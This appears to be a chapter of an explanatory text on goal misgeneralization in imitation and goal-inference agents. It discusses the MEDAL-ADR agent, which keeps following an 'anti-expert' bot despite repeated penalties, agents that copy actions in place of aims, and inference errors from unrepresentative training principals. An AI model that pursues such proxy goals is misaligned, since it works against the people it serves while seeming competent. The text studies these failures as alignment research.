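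MEDAL-ADR never reached that phase, by design. Domain randomization widened the range of worlds when CT rose above 0.85 and narrowed it when CT fell below 0.75, which kept the tasks hard enough that learning from the expert always earned more reward than working alone. Bhoopchand and colleagues say they avoided the last phase out of expediency, because they wanted an agent that was good at learning from others. That choice probably also removed much of the pressure to learn what a penalty means. An agent from the last phase might still have followed a wrong partner, since it too had met only correct ones, but it would have been able to work alone instead.

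### New worlds, but never a wrong partner

MEDAL-ADR did well on tasks outside its training. For some of these, a team member who knew the order walked through each task, and the researchers replayed the recording as the agent's partner. In empty worlds with four spheres, CT reached 0.85, even though the agent had trained in smaller worlds with five spheres and a scripted bot that moves differently from a person. CT was lower on tasks with five spheres.

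After the expert left, the agent kept going round the correct order for several stretches of 900 steps, although each training episode had lasted only 1,800 steps. Bhoopchand and colleagues borrowed a method from animal psychology to check that the agent was using its partner's information, and not just acting differently because a partner was present. They had the expert demonstrate either an order or its reverse, which earn the same reward. In 1,000 trials, every full cycle the agent completed went in the direction the expert had shown.

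The agent could still pick up and remember the order with up to 30% noise in the expert's movements, although it had never encountered such noise in training. It could follow the expert successfully with 50% noise.

These results don't show whether the agent had learned to infer the order from whatever partner it had or just to follow that partner, because the partner was right in every test. The recorded human knew the order, and a noisy expert still heads for the correct spheres. None of the tests was therefore a distinguishing case for the agent's inference rule, even when the world was new. Training had the same gap. According to the supplement to *Learning Few-Shot Imitation as Cultural Transmission*, the only traits of the expert that randomization varied were its speed and how often it appeared or disappeared, so the agent never trained with a partner that was wrong.

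The tests also have two smaller gaps. All the human recordings came from one person, so they are weak evidence of how the agent would do with people in general. The tests don't establish whether the agent remembers an order of spheres or just a path over the ground. Bhoopchand and colleagues suggest moving the spheres when the expert leaves, which would distinguish the two.

### The anti-expert

The researchers found this failure themselves. In one episode, they had the bot walk the correct order for 900 steps and then switch to a wrong one, and the agent kept following the bot. In another, the bot walked a wrong order from the start and left halfway through, and the agent continued on the wrong path alone. These are plots of single episodes, so they show that the failure occurs but not how often.

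Shah and colleagues tested whether the agent follows whoever is present. They paired the fully trained MEDAL-ADR agent with the expert, with a bot that moves at random, and with an *anti-expert*, a bot that always goes to a wrong sphere next. Each pairing ran with 100 random seeds in worlds 32 metres wide, with obstacles and five spheres, and the partner stayed for the whole episode. With the expert, the agent typically visited the spheres in the correct order on its first try. With the anti-expert, it kept following and scored far worse than a random policy. Doing nothing or acting at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

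In a flat world of the same size with five spheres, a scripted bot that kept to the correct order scored 23.5 on average. By a rough calculation, a bot that visited spheres at the same pace but always chose a wrong one would score a little below −20, because it would gain a point for the first sphere and lose one for each of the others. An agent that followed it closely would score about the same. Obstacles slow everyone down, so scores in the actual test would be closer to zero, but each extra lap would still lower the agent's score.

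The agent's past reward was one of its observations, so it observed a −1 after each wrong sphere. Shah and colleagues would have wanted it to follow the anti-expert to the first two spheres, get a penalty at the second, and then stop following and explore to find the correct order.

It is unclear whether the agent could have done that, as their definition of goal misgeneralization requires. Bhoopchand and colleagues report that MEDAL-ADR cannot solve the task without a bot, so it may have lacked the skill to find the order alone. But it could have avoided most of the damage without that skill by walking away from the spheres, as the agents that trained alone had learned to do. The anti-expert result clearly shows an agent skilfully pursuing the wrong thing, but it shows less clearly that the agent was able to do the right one.

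### Whether the agent behaved sensibly

Bhoopchand and colleagues say the result is unsurprising, since the agent had only ever met near-perfect experts. The agent arguably behaved sensibly. If every previous partner was right, a penalty is more likely to mean that the agent made a mistake than that its partner did, and the best response is to follow more carefully.

Bayes' rule makes this argument exact. Suppose a share $p$ of partners is unreliable. Suppose also that an agent following an unreliable partner gets a penalty on 90% of its visits to spheres, and one following a reliable partner gets a penalty on 2% of them, when it clips a wrong sphere by accident. If visits are independent, then after $k$ penalties in a row the probability that the partner is unreliable is

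$$P(\text{unreliable}\mid k)=\frac{p\cdot 0.9^{k}}{p\cdot 0.9^{k}+(1-p)\cdot 0.02^{k}}.$$

Each penalty multiplies the odds by 0.9/0.02, or 45.

| Share of unreliable partners | After 1 penalty | After 2 | After 3 | After 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.005% | 0.2% | 8% | 80% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4% | 67% | 99% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 31% | 95% | 99.9% | over 99.9% |

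If 1 in 100 partners is unreliable, it still makes sense to follow after one penalty. Counting only the next sphere, following gains 0.96 points on average with a reliable partner and loses 0.8 with an unreliable one, so it is worthwhile until the probability that the partner is unreliable passes about 55%. A second penalty raises the probability well above that, so an ideal reader would stop following after losing two points.

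If $p$ is exactly zero, the numerator is zero for any $k$, so no number of penalties changes the result. An ideal reader that assumed the training distribution covered every possibility would follow the anti-expert forever, attributing even a hundred penalties in a row to bad luck. In this sense, the agent behaved as it was trained to.

However, the same argument could be used to excuse any proxy goal, because such a goal is sensible for an agent that assumes its training situations are the only ones possible. The CoinRun agent also did what its training called for, because the coin had always been at the right-hand end. The table also shows how extreme this assumption has to be. A reader that thinks one partner in a million might be unreliable will probably conclude after four penalties that it has found one. People would expect at least that much doubt from an assistant they hired.

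Training did not give the network a prior of zero as an explicit belief either. When all partners are reliable, a network that would leave after several penalties earns practically the same reward as one that would never leave, so training hardly favours either. This is the underspecification argument applied to trust. The designers' choices and the network's biases determined the outcome, and the attention loss, which made the agent keep track of its partner, may have made it more likely to follow.

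Measurements inside the network suggest that the penalties had some effect when the agent was alone. Bhoopchand and colleagues found one memory unit, which they call a goal neuron, whose activity jumps whenever the agent enters a sphere. Penalties made the jump smaller when no expert was present, but not when the expert was there. They think the unit may track the agent's expectation of reward. If so, information about the mistake was reaching the network, but the expert's presence overrode it. This evidence comes from one unit in a few episodes, so it is only a hint about how the inference rule works.

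More context did not help this agent, which kept following whoever was present despite continued penalties. By the standard set out earlier, that is what one would expect if the proxy problem had moved into the inference rule. MEDAL-ADR had no fixed order stored in its weights and could learn a new one from a single demonstration, but it had stored the rule of using the order of whoever was present.

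### Teaching an agent whom to trust

Bhoopchand and colleagues propose training the agent with a variety of experts, including noisy ones and ones whose objectives differ from the agent's. They hypothesize that it would then learn to choose what to learn from each partner and when to explore alone. Shah and colleagues endorse the idea but caution, as noted earlier, that designers cannot foresee everything that will vary.

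One unreliable partner in a hundred is enough for an ideal reader, as the table indicates, but may be too few to train a network. As with the detours in the office, a rare case may lower the average score too little for training to correct. Suppose an agent that always follows scores about 23 with an expert and −20 with an anti-expert, while an agent that leaves the anti-expert after two penalties and finds the order itself still scores nearly 20. If 1% of partners are anti-experts, always following loses about 0.4 points per episode on average, which is less than 2% of the score. Training gives a network little incentive to learn distrust if it would lose more than that by wrongly suspecting good partners. So designers would probably want many more unreliable partners in training than they expect in use, at least until the agent has learned to tell them from reliable ones.

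Training would also have to teach the agent to use the penalties to tell reliable partners from unreliable ones. If all the unreliable bots in training moved jerkily, or were always present from the first step, the agent could learn to distrust jerky movement or early arrival, and an anti-expert that moved smoothly would fool it. An agent that judges its partner early and never revises that judgment would also fail with a partner that is right for 900 steps and then wrong, like the bot in Bhoopchand and colleagues' episode. Training would have to include partners that go wrong late, and others that make a few mistakes and recover.

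GoalCycle3D grew out of GoalCycle, a flat grid game in *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020). In that paper, agents with an extra loss that helped them model the expert also trained alongside imperfect experts. They did better than agents that trained alone but worse than those that trained with near-optimal experts, and only one of five training runs produced an agent that beat the imperfect experts. This is encouraging for the proposal because it shows that an agent can benefit from a partner that makes mistakes. But the imperfect experts were still worth following, so training with them does not teach an agent when to stop.

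*Peer Learning* (2023) deals with that decision directly. A group of agents learns a task from scratch while recommending actions to one another, and each agent decides whether to follow a peer's recommendation based on the rewards it got from following that peer before. The paper treats this as a bandit problem in which the peers are the options, and it lets the expected rewards change over time because the peers are learning too. An agent with this mechanism would have good reason to stop following the anti-expert after a few penalties. But the designers wrote the rule for trust, and the agent only estimates how much each peer's advice is worth. The method is a practical alternative to meta-training when a designer knows in advance that rewards will be visible and that advice will come from identifiable peers. It does not show that an agent would learn selective trust from varied partners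 alone.

An agent may also have reason to ignore a partner that is competent but wants something else. If two people in a kitchen are cooking different dishes, copying the better cook will not help the other one. *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (2023) concerns how people can choose whom to imitate by how similar the other's goals are to their own. It also notes that imitation learning in robotics typically assumes a single possible demonstrator. Under that assumption, a machine never has to determine whether the demonstrator shares its goal. In GoalCycle3D, a bot with a different rewarded order and a bot that is simply mistaken look the same to the agent, since following either leads to penalties. An agent that serves people needs to distinguish the two cases, because it should discount a mistaken principal's actions but keep that principal's goal, and it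 should not adopt a bystander's goal at all.

### Selective trust in children

Children have to solve a similar problem. *Children as cultural explorers* (Gelpi and Buchsbaum, 2022) treats selective trust, imitation and teaching as part of what prepares children to learn from their culture. In a typical experiment on selective trust, a child watches two adults name familiar objects. One calls a ball a ball and the other calls it a shoe. Each adult then gives a different made-up word for an object the child has never seen, and the experimenter asks the child what it is called. Children of about four tend to choose the word of the adult who was right before.

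This is close to what Bhoopchand and colleagues hope varied partners would teach an agent. Besides having met people who are wrong, the child has another advantage over MEDAL-ADR. It already knows what a ball is, so it can identify the unreliable adult before it has to rely on either of them. MEDAL-ADR had no independent knowledge of the order, so it could find out that its partner was wrong only by following it and being penalized. A designer could give an agent a similar advantage by letting it learn part of the order before the partner arrives. If the partner then contradicted that part, the agent could tell it was wrong without being penalized.

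## Copying actions instead of aims

An agent can also misread a principal who is present, competent and well-meaning. In GoalCycle3D, the agent followed the wrong demonstrator. An agent that watches the right person still has to decide what to learn from the demonstration, and it can earn full reward by copying the movements or the result without representing the aim.

### Three ways to use a demonstration

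Write a demonstration as a sequence of states and actions, $\tau=(s_0,a_0,s_1,\dots,a_{T-1},s_T)$. An agent could apply any of these inference rules to it:

- *Repeat the actions*: perform $a_0,\dots,a_{T-1}$ in order.
- *Reproduce the outcome*: bring the world to $s_T$ by any route.
- *Pursue the intended outcome*: work out which goal $g$ best explains $\tau$, then act to achieve $g$.

*What's Special about Human Imitation?*, which compares people with apes raised among them, similarly separates what an observer can see (movements and end states) from what it cannot (intentions and causes). Only the last rule depends on something the observer cannot see.

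Suppose every demonstrator in training succeeds by the lowest-cost route, and the agent has the same body and starts in the same place. Repeating the actions then leads to $s_T$, which satisfies $g$ at the lowest cost, so all three rules earn the full return under $R_g$. *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes behaviour cloning, a common training method, as adjusting a policy to minimize $\mathbb{E}[-\log \pi(a\mid s)]$ over an expert's states and actions. This objective doesn't include the goal, and a policy can reach the minimum without representing what the expert was trying to achieve.

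Robots that learn from demonstrations in their context often have the same gap. According to *ICLR* (2026), a paper on in-context imitation, the usual method is to fill the context with states and actions and have the model predict the robot's next action directly. In a cluttered scene, the same actions may fit several objectives, so a model can predict them well without identifying which objective the person had.

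The rules come apart when the demonstrator or the agent's situation changes. Suppose that the principal shows the agent how to shelve a book.

| Situation | Repeat the actions | Reproduce the outcome | Pursue the intended outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The book slips and falls | Lifts the book and drops it | Lays the book on the floor | Shelves the book |
| The principal moves a vase that blocks the way; nothing blocks the agent's way | Moves the vase | Moves the vase | Leaves the vase alone |
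| The agent starts a metre to the left | Lets go of the book in mid-air | Shelves the book | Shelves the book |
| The principal's arm is in a sling, so the book goes on a low shelf instead of beside the rest of its series | Uses the low shelf, one-handed | Uses the low shelf | Puts the book with its series |

Testing an agent from a new starting point reveals whether it is only repeating actions, but doesn't distinguish between the other two rules. A robot that still succeeds after someone rearranges its table may not have inferred why anyone wanted the objects where it puts them.

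### Unfinished acts

Developmental psychologists faced the same problem with children too young to explain themselves. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) solved it by showing 18-month-olds an adult who tried to do something and failed. He built five toys that the children could not have seen before, including a dumbbell that came apart when pulled hard and a box with a recessed button that sounded a buzzer when pressed with a stick. He divided 40 children into four groups of ten. One group saw the adult complete each act. A second saw the adult try and fail three times, with his hand slipping off the end of the dumbbell or the stick landing beside the button. A third saw the adult handle the toys for the same length of time without seeming to attempt anything, and the fourth saw no demonstration.

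Each child then had 20 seconds with each toy. Children who had seen only failures performed the intended act in 80% of trials, compared with 76% for those who had seen it done, 20% for those who had seen the toy handled aimlessly, and 24% for those who had seen no demonstration. The children who had seen failures didn't find the act by trial and error. They took 5.1 seconds on average, not significantly longer than the 4.0 seconds taken by children who had seen it completed.

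Copying the adult's actions would have meant letting a hand slip off the dumbbell, and copying the outcome would have meant leaving it in one piece. These children did neither, though they were quite willing to copy. After watching the adult's aimless handling, nine out of ten children copied at least one of the pointless movements, such as pushing inwards on the ends of the dumbbell. Only two of the other 30 children made any of these movements.

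To test whether the failed pull simply drew attention to the ends of the dumbbell, Meltzoff built a device with pincers that gripped the dumbbell, pulled and slipped off as the hand had done. Of 30 children who watched a person, 60% pulled the dumbbell apart, against 10% of 30 who watched the device. The two groups watched equally closely, and neither seemed frightened. This makes it unlikely that the motion alone suggested the goal. But the comparison used one toy, and no group saw the device succeed, so it does not show whether children don't attribute goals to a machine or are less inclined to copy one.

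Some recent methods for robots would fail Meltzoff's test because of how they work. *Rational Inverse Reasoning* (Zandonati, Lozano-Pérez and Kaelbling, 2025) infers a person's intent from one to three demonstrations. A vision-language model, which takes images and text, proposes short programs that each describe a possible task, and a planner scores how sensible the demonstration would have been if that were the task. But the scoring first checks whether the demonstration satisfies the proposed task, and gives the program a likelihood of zero if it doesn't. "Pull the dumbbell apart" would therefore be ruled out, because the adult never managed it.

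*Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) deals with bad demonstrations more directly. It starts from the observation that a robot mimicking a person who often misses a puck learns to miss the puck. The method adds actions close to the demonstrated ones, assuming the teacher may have meant one of those, and looks for a simple, consistent policy that explains the enlarged set. That should help with a slip of the joystick. It is less clear that this would help with a teacher whose whole approach was wrong, because the intended actions might be nowhere near the ones the robot saw.

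### Steps that were not part of the aim

Some steps in a demonstration are accidents. *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)*, a set of tests for young children, includes a task in which the experimenter flaps the top of a box and says "Whoops!", then presses a button and says "There!", and the box opens to show a fish. A child passes by pressing the button without flapping the top. But a child who copied only the adult's last action before the fish appeared would also pass, without understanding accidents or intentions.

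Other steps are deliberate but needed only because of the demonstrator's circumstances, like moving the vase. *Motion Reasoning for Goal-Based Imitation Learning* (Huang, Chao and colleagues, 2019) describes an early robotic test built around such steps. People cooked spam or tomato soup in a mock-up kitchen, where a cracker box, mustard bottle or sugar box stood in the way. In some tasks the cook moved the obstacle only to clear a path, while in others putting it in a particular place was part of the goal. The researchers recorded 96 videos, four for each of 24 tasks, and tested whether their system could identify the exact goal.

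Their method compares two explanations of each movement, that the person wanted the object in its new place or that the person wanted it out of the way. If the object moved along a path $\xi$ from $s$ to $q$, then under a candidate goal $g$

$$P(\xi\mid g)\;\propto\;\frac{\exp\!\big(-C(\xi)-C(\xi^{*}_{q\to g})\big)}{\exp\!\big(-C(\xi^{*}_{s\to g})\big)},$$

where $C$ is the cost of a path and $\xi^{*}$ is the cheapest path between two points. The expression is largest when the person wasted no effort on the way to $g$.

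Suppose moving a box takes 1 unit of effort for every 10 centimetres. The box would be out of the way after 10 centimetres, but the person carries it 50 centimetres straight into the storage area. This wastes no effort if the person meant to store the box, but 4 units if they only meant to clear the way. If both aims were equally likely beforehand, the probability that the person meant to store the box is $1/(1+e^{-4})$, or 98%. Now suppose the nearest clear spot is 20 centimetres to the side and just inside the storage area, which the person could have reached by pushing the box 10 centimetres straight back. Moving the box to the side wastes no effort if the person meant to clear the way, but 1 unit if they meant to store it, so the probability that they meant to clear the way is about 73%.

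The system identified the exact goal in 47% of tests. A version that counted every change the person had made as part of the goal succeeded in 24%, and the best earlier method in 26%. Treating everything true in the final frame as the goal never succeeded, but that is a slightly unfair test of reproducing the outcome, because it also counts facts that were true before the person did anything. The 24% better measures how well a robot in this kitchen can infer goals from outcomes alone. Even the full system failed in more than half the tests, and Huang and colleagues assume that the demonstrator is trying to make the goal clear.

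Zandonati and colleagues apply the same logic to longer tasks. They count a detour as evidence of a subgoal only if a more direct plan would otherwise have been better. If the corridor is closed, a person's walking through the kitchen to the office is no evidence that the kitchen matters. Their score also accounts for how an action is done. Suppose that only 5% of the sensible ways to put a mug on a coaster keep it upright throughout. If the person keeps it upright, the explanation "on the coaster, and upright all the way" gains a factor of 20 over "on the coaster". Compared with planning by a vision-language model without such reasoning, the method raised success in new scenes by 34 percentage points after one demonstration and by 28 after three.

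In both systems, the designers supplied the principle of efficient action. The results show that a machine given this principle can separate aims from incidental steps, but not that training an agent on many tasks would produce the principle.

### A demonstrator with full hands

The best-known test of a constrained demonstrator is an experiment that Gergely, Bekkering and Király published in 2002. A woman lights a lamp by touching it with her forehead while a 14-month-old watches. Some infants see her do this with her hands free, while others see her do it after she has pretended to be cold and is using both hands to hold a blanket around herself.

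*Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants* (Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues, 2012) repeated the experiment and found similar results. After watching a woman touch a lamp with her head, 10 of 14 infants copied her when her hands had been free, and 4 of 14 did when her hands had been holding a blanket. Every infant also touched the lamp with a hand at some point. On the original interpretation, infants reason that a woman who could have used her hands must have had some purpose in using her head, whereas a woman with full hands had no choice, so an infant with free hands need not copy her. If this is right, the infants were pursuing the intended outcome and treating an odd method as evidence about it.

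Beisert and colleagues suspected a simpler explanation, that infants may have looked at the blanket instead of the head touch because a person wrapped to the neck is a strange sight. So in a new condition, the woman wrapped herself up five minutes earlier and played ball with the infant using her feet. This made it more obvious that her hands were unavailable, so on the reasoning account the infants should have copied her even less. But 11 of 15 copied the head touch. In another condition, her hands were free but she put two red smileys on the table as a distraction. There, 8 of 15 infants copied her, which was not significantly different from either of the original results.

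Beisert and colleagues conclude that their findings rule out rational inference as the explanation. The familiarization result is strong evidence against the original reading, though it comes from only 15 infants. *Thirteen- to Sixteen-Months Old Infants Are Able to Imitate a Novel Act* also found no sign of rational inference. In that study, 10 of 20 children imitated when the adult's hands were covered and 4 of 10 when they were visible, again too few to rule out a modest effect. Another rival account is that infants copy more when their posture matches the adult's, but Buttelmann and Zmyj (2012), in *Evaluating the empirical evidence for the two-stage-model of infant imitation*, argue that the results offered for it have other explanations.

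An agent could also pass this kind of test through distraction, without inferring the demonstrator's goal. If the constrained demonstrators always look unusual, an agent that loses track of the movement when something conspicuous appears will not copy it, and will seem to have taken the constraint into account. Varying the conspicuous feature separately from the constraint, as Beisert and colleagues did, would reveal this.

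### Different bodies and different scenes

Copying an expert's actions assumes that the imitator has the same kind of body. Burnwal and colleagues point out that a robot with a low top speed cannot mimic a fast one step by step. Methods that learn only from the states an expert passes through avoid this problem, but they still struggle when the imitator's body responds differently to the same actions, because it may be unable to follow the expert's exact path. Some methods then try to match how often the expert visits each state, which is a looser form of copying but still doesn't take into account what the expert is trying to achieve.

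*The Imitator Game* (Zhou, Cai and colleagues, 2026) arranges such mismatches on a scale. A two-armed robot watches a video of a person doing a task, then has to do it in its own scene without being told which level it faces. If the person steeps a tea bag, the easiest level gives the robot the same objects in the same places, so the person's motion would still work. At the second level, the tea bag has moved. At the third, loose tea leaves replace the bag. At the last, the robot has only matcha powder, which it has to mix instead of steep.

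The models were trained on recordings that paired human videos with robot episodes at all four levels. For the results below, they then received ten robot demonstrations of each of five new tasks, and people judged from video whether the physical robot succeeded.

| Model | Same scene | Objects moved | Same kind of object | Different kind of object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSkill | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.56 | 0.29 |
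| π0.5 | 0.44 | 0.35 | 0.37 | 0.28 |
| ACT | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Diffusion Policy | 0.33 | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| Average | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.29 |

The average success rate hardly changes until the object's function changes, when a robot needs to know the purpose as well as the result. XSkill, the best model on the first three levels, loses almost half its success when the function changes.

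The robots may have understood the purpose but lacked the skill to achieve it with an unfamiliar object, so their failures don't show that they had only learned to copy. The π0.5 figures give some support to this explanation. Instead of the video, that model received a detailed, hand-checked caption that stated the intent of the task, and it still did worst at the last level. But the caption also described the person's motions, so it may have led the model to copy them. To tell a wrong aim from a missing skill, someone would have to count how often a robot makes the motions of steeping when it has only powder.

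Without the ten extra demonstrations, the best model in simulation succeeded on 13% of attempts at new tasks. One version of ACT succeeded on 81% of attempts at tasks from its training but only 2% at new ones, even though the new tasks were simpler. It may have used the video mainly to recognize which known task to perform, in which case it was neither copying the person nor inferring an aim. XSkill did better on the physical robot, succeeding on 29% of attempts at new tasks.

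Zhou and colleagues doubt that more data alone will teach a model to imitate intent. Their results don't rule this out, since success after the extra demonstrations rose at every level as the training recordings grew from 15 tasks to 45. But each task had only one substitution per level, so the training does little to make a model learn what substitutes have in common.

### When copying is the right policy

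An agent that drops every step it can't explain will sometimes drop one that matters. Suppose the office agent's principal stops at the kitchen on the way to the target room, either for coffee or for a key that the agent will also need. Let $q$ be the probability that the stop is for a key. An agent that copies the stop takes twelve steps and earns 0.4 either way. One that goes straight to the room earns 0.8 if it needs no key, but if it does need one, it ends up outside a locked door and earns −0.2. Its expected return is $0.8(1-q)-0.2q = 0.8-q$, so copying the stop is better whenever $q$ exceeds 0.4. An agent that knows it cannot see the reasons for its principal's actions should therefore copy many of them in a building where most doors are locked.

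The children in Meltzoff's study who pushed on the ends of the dumbbell may have copied the adult in case the action was useful. He handled a strange toy in a particular way, they had no idea what it was for, and copying him took almost no effort. In a separate group that saw him try and fail to do something, most children did what he was trying to do.

Sometimes the aim is to do something in a particular way, as with a dance or a signature, and an agent that takes a shortcut to the end state fails to achieve it. Copying is also a reasonable default when the agent shares the demonstrator's body and circumstances and the demonstrator rarely makes mistakes. It becomes a proxy goal when the agent keeps copying after those conditions no longer hold.

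### Passing for the wrong reason

A designer might respond by including failed attempts in training, with demonstrators who slip, drop things and miss. The agent could still learn a shortcut such as "continue any movement that stops short". An agent following this rule would correctly pull the dumbbell apart and push the button, but it would also keep pouring after a principal stops filling a cup because it is nearly full.

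A test is harder to pass by accident if it pairs demonstrations that look alike but have different aims. Huang and colleagues' kitchen videos have this structure, because the same box may end up in a new place whether or not the cook wants it there. A system that always counts the move as part of the goal, or never does, will fail on some of the videos.

Even then, the cue that separates the aims may be narrow. In Huang and colleagues' kitchen, the cue is the distance and direction the object travels, compared with the most efficient path. A network trained on many such videos might learn to treat only long moves as intentional. It would then misread a cook who carries an obstacle to the far cupboard just to get it out of sight.

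## Fitting the principals met in training

An agent that infers its principal's goal from behaviour, rather than following or copying the principal, can still pursue the wrong goal. To infer goals from behaviour, it needs a model of how people with a given goal behave. It learns that model only from the principals in its meta-training distribution, so it may interpret everyone else as if they were one of those principals. This is harder to notice than the earlier proxies because the agent's reasoning can be sound at every step.

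### An error in the likelihood or in the prior

An agent that infers goals with Bayes' rule, $P(g\mid c)\propto P(c\mid g)\,P(g)$, can be wrong about the likelihood $P(c\mid g)$, which describes how principals act when they want $g$, or about the prior $P(g)$, which describes how often they want it. More evidence usually corrects an error in the prior, but it can make the effect of an error in the likelihood worse.

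Suppose the office agent has a camera that shows only the first four steps of its principal's walk. The principal is going either to the archive, six steps east along a corridor, or to the studio, four steps east and four steps north. Passages cross at every step, so many routes to the studio are equally short. In training, principals going to the studio chose at random between east and north whenever both were on a shortest route.

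The agent sees a new principal take four steps east. Everyone going to the archive does this, but a training principal going to the studio would do it with probability $(1/2)^4 = 1/16$. If both rooms are equally common, the probability of "archive" is $1/(1+1/16)$, or 94%. That is correct for the principals met in training, but this principal, who is going to the studio, always walks east as far as she needs to before turning north. She would start the same way whichever room she wanted, so the correct probability is 50%.

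In the next case, a principal with ordinary habits wants the archive, and an agent has been trained on principals who wanted the studio 99 times in 100. The table shows how strongly each agent believes the principal wants the wrong room after watching the same four steps on one, two or three trips.

| Trips watched | Wrong likelihood: belief in "archive" | Wrong prior: belief in "studio" |
|---|---|---|
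| 1 | 94% | 86% |
| 2 | 99.6% | 28% |
| 3 | 99.98% | 2% |

The agent with the wrong prior recovers because each trip is evidence against its mistaken belief, though it could not recover if its prior for the archive were exactly zero. The agent with the wrong likelihood becomes more certain with each trip because it treats each repetition of the same habit as new evidence.

An agent that allowed for the habit would do better. If it assumed that 10% of principals always go east first, its belief in "archive" would be 86% after one trip and would never pass 91%, however many identical trips it saw. It could also learn the habit from trips whose destination it knew. After seeing her go east first on two trips to the studio, it would be 97% sure that she always does, and would treat another eastward start as almost no evidence of her destination. Inferring intent therefore sometimes requires learning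 how a principal behaves as well as what she wants.

*GRAIL* (2026) reports a similar failure in software that recognizes goals. In its demonstrations, set in a small grid with two goals, the demonstrator always took the same one of several equally short paths. An existing method that gave those paths equal value could not reliably tell the goals apart from the first 20–40% of the path. Methods that learned a policy from ten of these demonstrations per goal identified the goal perfectly. But these methods had learned the habit from the same demonstrators they were tested on. A demonstrator with a different habit could mislead them as the new principal misled the office agent.

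### Inverse reinforcement learning

Inverse reinforcement learning estimates a reward function from behaviour, so it needs an explicit model of the principal. Many reward functions usually fit the same demonstrations, and they can lead to different behaviour in a new environment, as *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) points out. With only a few demonstrations, the choice among them depends heavily on the prior.

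Xu, Ratner and colleagues (2019), in *Learning a Prior over Intent via Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, learned that prior from other tasks. Their method works as follows:

1. Assume that a demonstrator takes path $\tau$ with probability $p(\tau)=\exp(R(\tau))/Z$, where $R(\tau)$ is the total reward along the path and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. A path worth one unit more is then about 2.7 times as likely.
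2. For each training task, adjust the weights of a reward network slightly so that a few demonstrations become more likely.
3. Score the adjusted network by how likely it makes other demonstrations of the same task.
4. Change the starting weights so that this score improves on average across tasks.

Unlike RL², this method adjusts the weights for each new task. The starting weights act as a prior, because reward functions the network can reach in a few small adjustments are in effect more probable than those far away. Xu and colleagues note that the match with Bayesian inference is only rough for deep networks. The likelihood comes entirely from the first step, which the researchers wrote by hand.

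Xu and colleagues tested the method in simulated houses, where an agent had to find places or carry objects between them. After meta-training on 1,004 tasks, the agent received five demonstrations of each new task. In familiar houses it succeeded on 77.3% of new tasks, compared with 65.4% for a network that learned each reward from scratch. In new houses the rates were 82.6% and 76.5%. These results show that the learned prior helps with new goals and new places, but they do not test the likelihood, because Xu and colleagues assume that every demonstrator follows the formula in the first step and that test tasks come from the same distribution as training tasks.

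Yu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Probabilistic Context Variables*, removed the need to label demonstrations by task. One network turns a demonstration into a hidden variable $m$, and another computes a reward that depends on $m$. Together they can produce a reward for a new task from a single demonstration. But the method assumes that the demonstrator maximizes reward plus a bonus for randomness, and that the new task comes from the training distribution $p(m)$. *Meta-Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean Field Games via Probabilistic Context Variables* (2025) extends the approach to large populations of interacting agents and keeps both assumptions.

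Under these assumptions, anything a demonstrator does consistently has to appear in the reward. If the demonstrations came from the principal who goes east first, the inferred reward would give some value to walking along the corridor. That would do no harm in her building, but the agent might also take the corridor in a building where it was a detour.

### Assistance games

An *assistance game* treats the principal and the agent as a team. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) describes a version in which a human and a robot take turns acting and share a reward $R(s,a^H,a^R;\theta)$, where $a^H$ and $a^R$ are their actions and $\theta$ is the human's goal, which the robot does not know. The robot starts with a prior $P_0(\theta)$, which both players know, and updates its beliefs after each human action. To solve the game, the designer looks for the pair of strategies $(\pi^H,\pi^R)$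 with the highest expected return. The robot has no fixed goal of its own, so it gains by watching the human and, when it is unsure, may gain by waiting.

The principal affects the game through both $P_0$ and $\pi^H$. How the robot interprets one of her actions depends on her whole strategy, including what she would have done if she had wanted something else.

For example, suppose a person wants either a row of three blocks or an L, which is the same row with a fourth block sticking out sideways at one end, and both goals are equally likely. If she lays blocks in random order, she will start an L with one of the row's three blocks 75% of the time. So if she starts with one of those blocks, the probability that she wants the row is $1/(1+0.75)$, or 57%. The best team strategy might be to lay the sideways block first whenever she wants an L. A robot that expected this would take any other first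 block as proof that she wanted the row. If she wanted an L but didn't know the strategy and started with one of the row's blocks, the robot would be certain of the wrong goal after one move.

A designer can avoid this by choosing $\pi^H$ to match real people instead of the ideal teammate. But then the robot's inferences are only as good as the designer's model of people.

### Acting and trying to be understood

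The strategy with the sideways block is a form of teaching. People who want others to understand them often act differently from people who just want to get something done, so the same movement can mean different things.

*Pragmatically Learning from Pedagogical Demonstrations in Multi-Goal Environments* (Caselles-Dupré, Sigaud and Chetouani, 2022) studied this with simulated robot arms. In one example, green and red blocks lie close together, a blue block is further away, and the teacher wants blue next to green. If the teacher moved the blue block over, it would end up near red as well, and a learner could not tell which of the two the teacher wanted it next to. Moving the green block to the blue one removes the ambiguity.

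A naive teacher was trained only to reach its goals, while a pedagogical teacher got an extra reward whenever it could infer its own goal from its own movements. In 500 ambiguous situations, the naive teacher's demonstrations were ambiguous 64% of the time, compared with 9% for the pedagogical teacher's.

The learner used Bayes' rule with a uniform prior over 35 goals. For the likelihood it used its own policy:

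$$P(g\mid d)\;\propto\;\prod_{i=1}^{n}\pi_L(a_i\mid s_i,g)\,P(g).$$

In effect, the learner worked out which goal would have made it act as the teacher did. During training, the teacher told it whether it was right. A "literal" learner received only this feedback, while a "pragmatic" learner also earned a reward for inferring its own goals from its own movements. The table shows how often each pairing of teacher and learner led the learner to the correct goal.

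| Teacher and learner | 100 demonstrations per goal | 1,000 demonstrations per goal |
|---|---|---|
| Naive, literal | 30.9% | 75.3% |
| Naive, pragmatic | 61.3% | 76.0% |
| Pedagogical, literal | 49.6% | 80.0% |
| Pedagogical, pragmatic | 69.2% | 84.7% |

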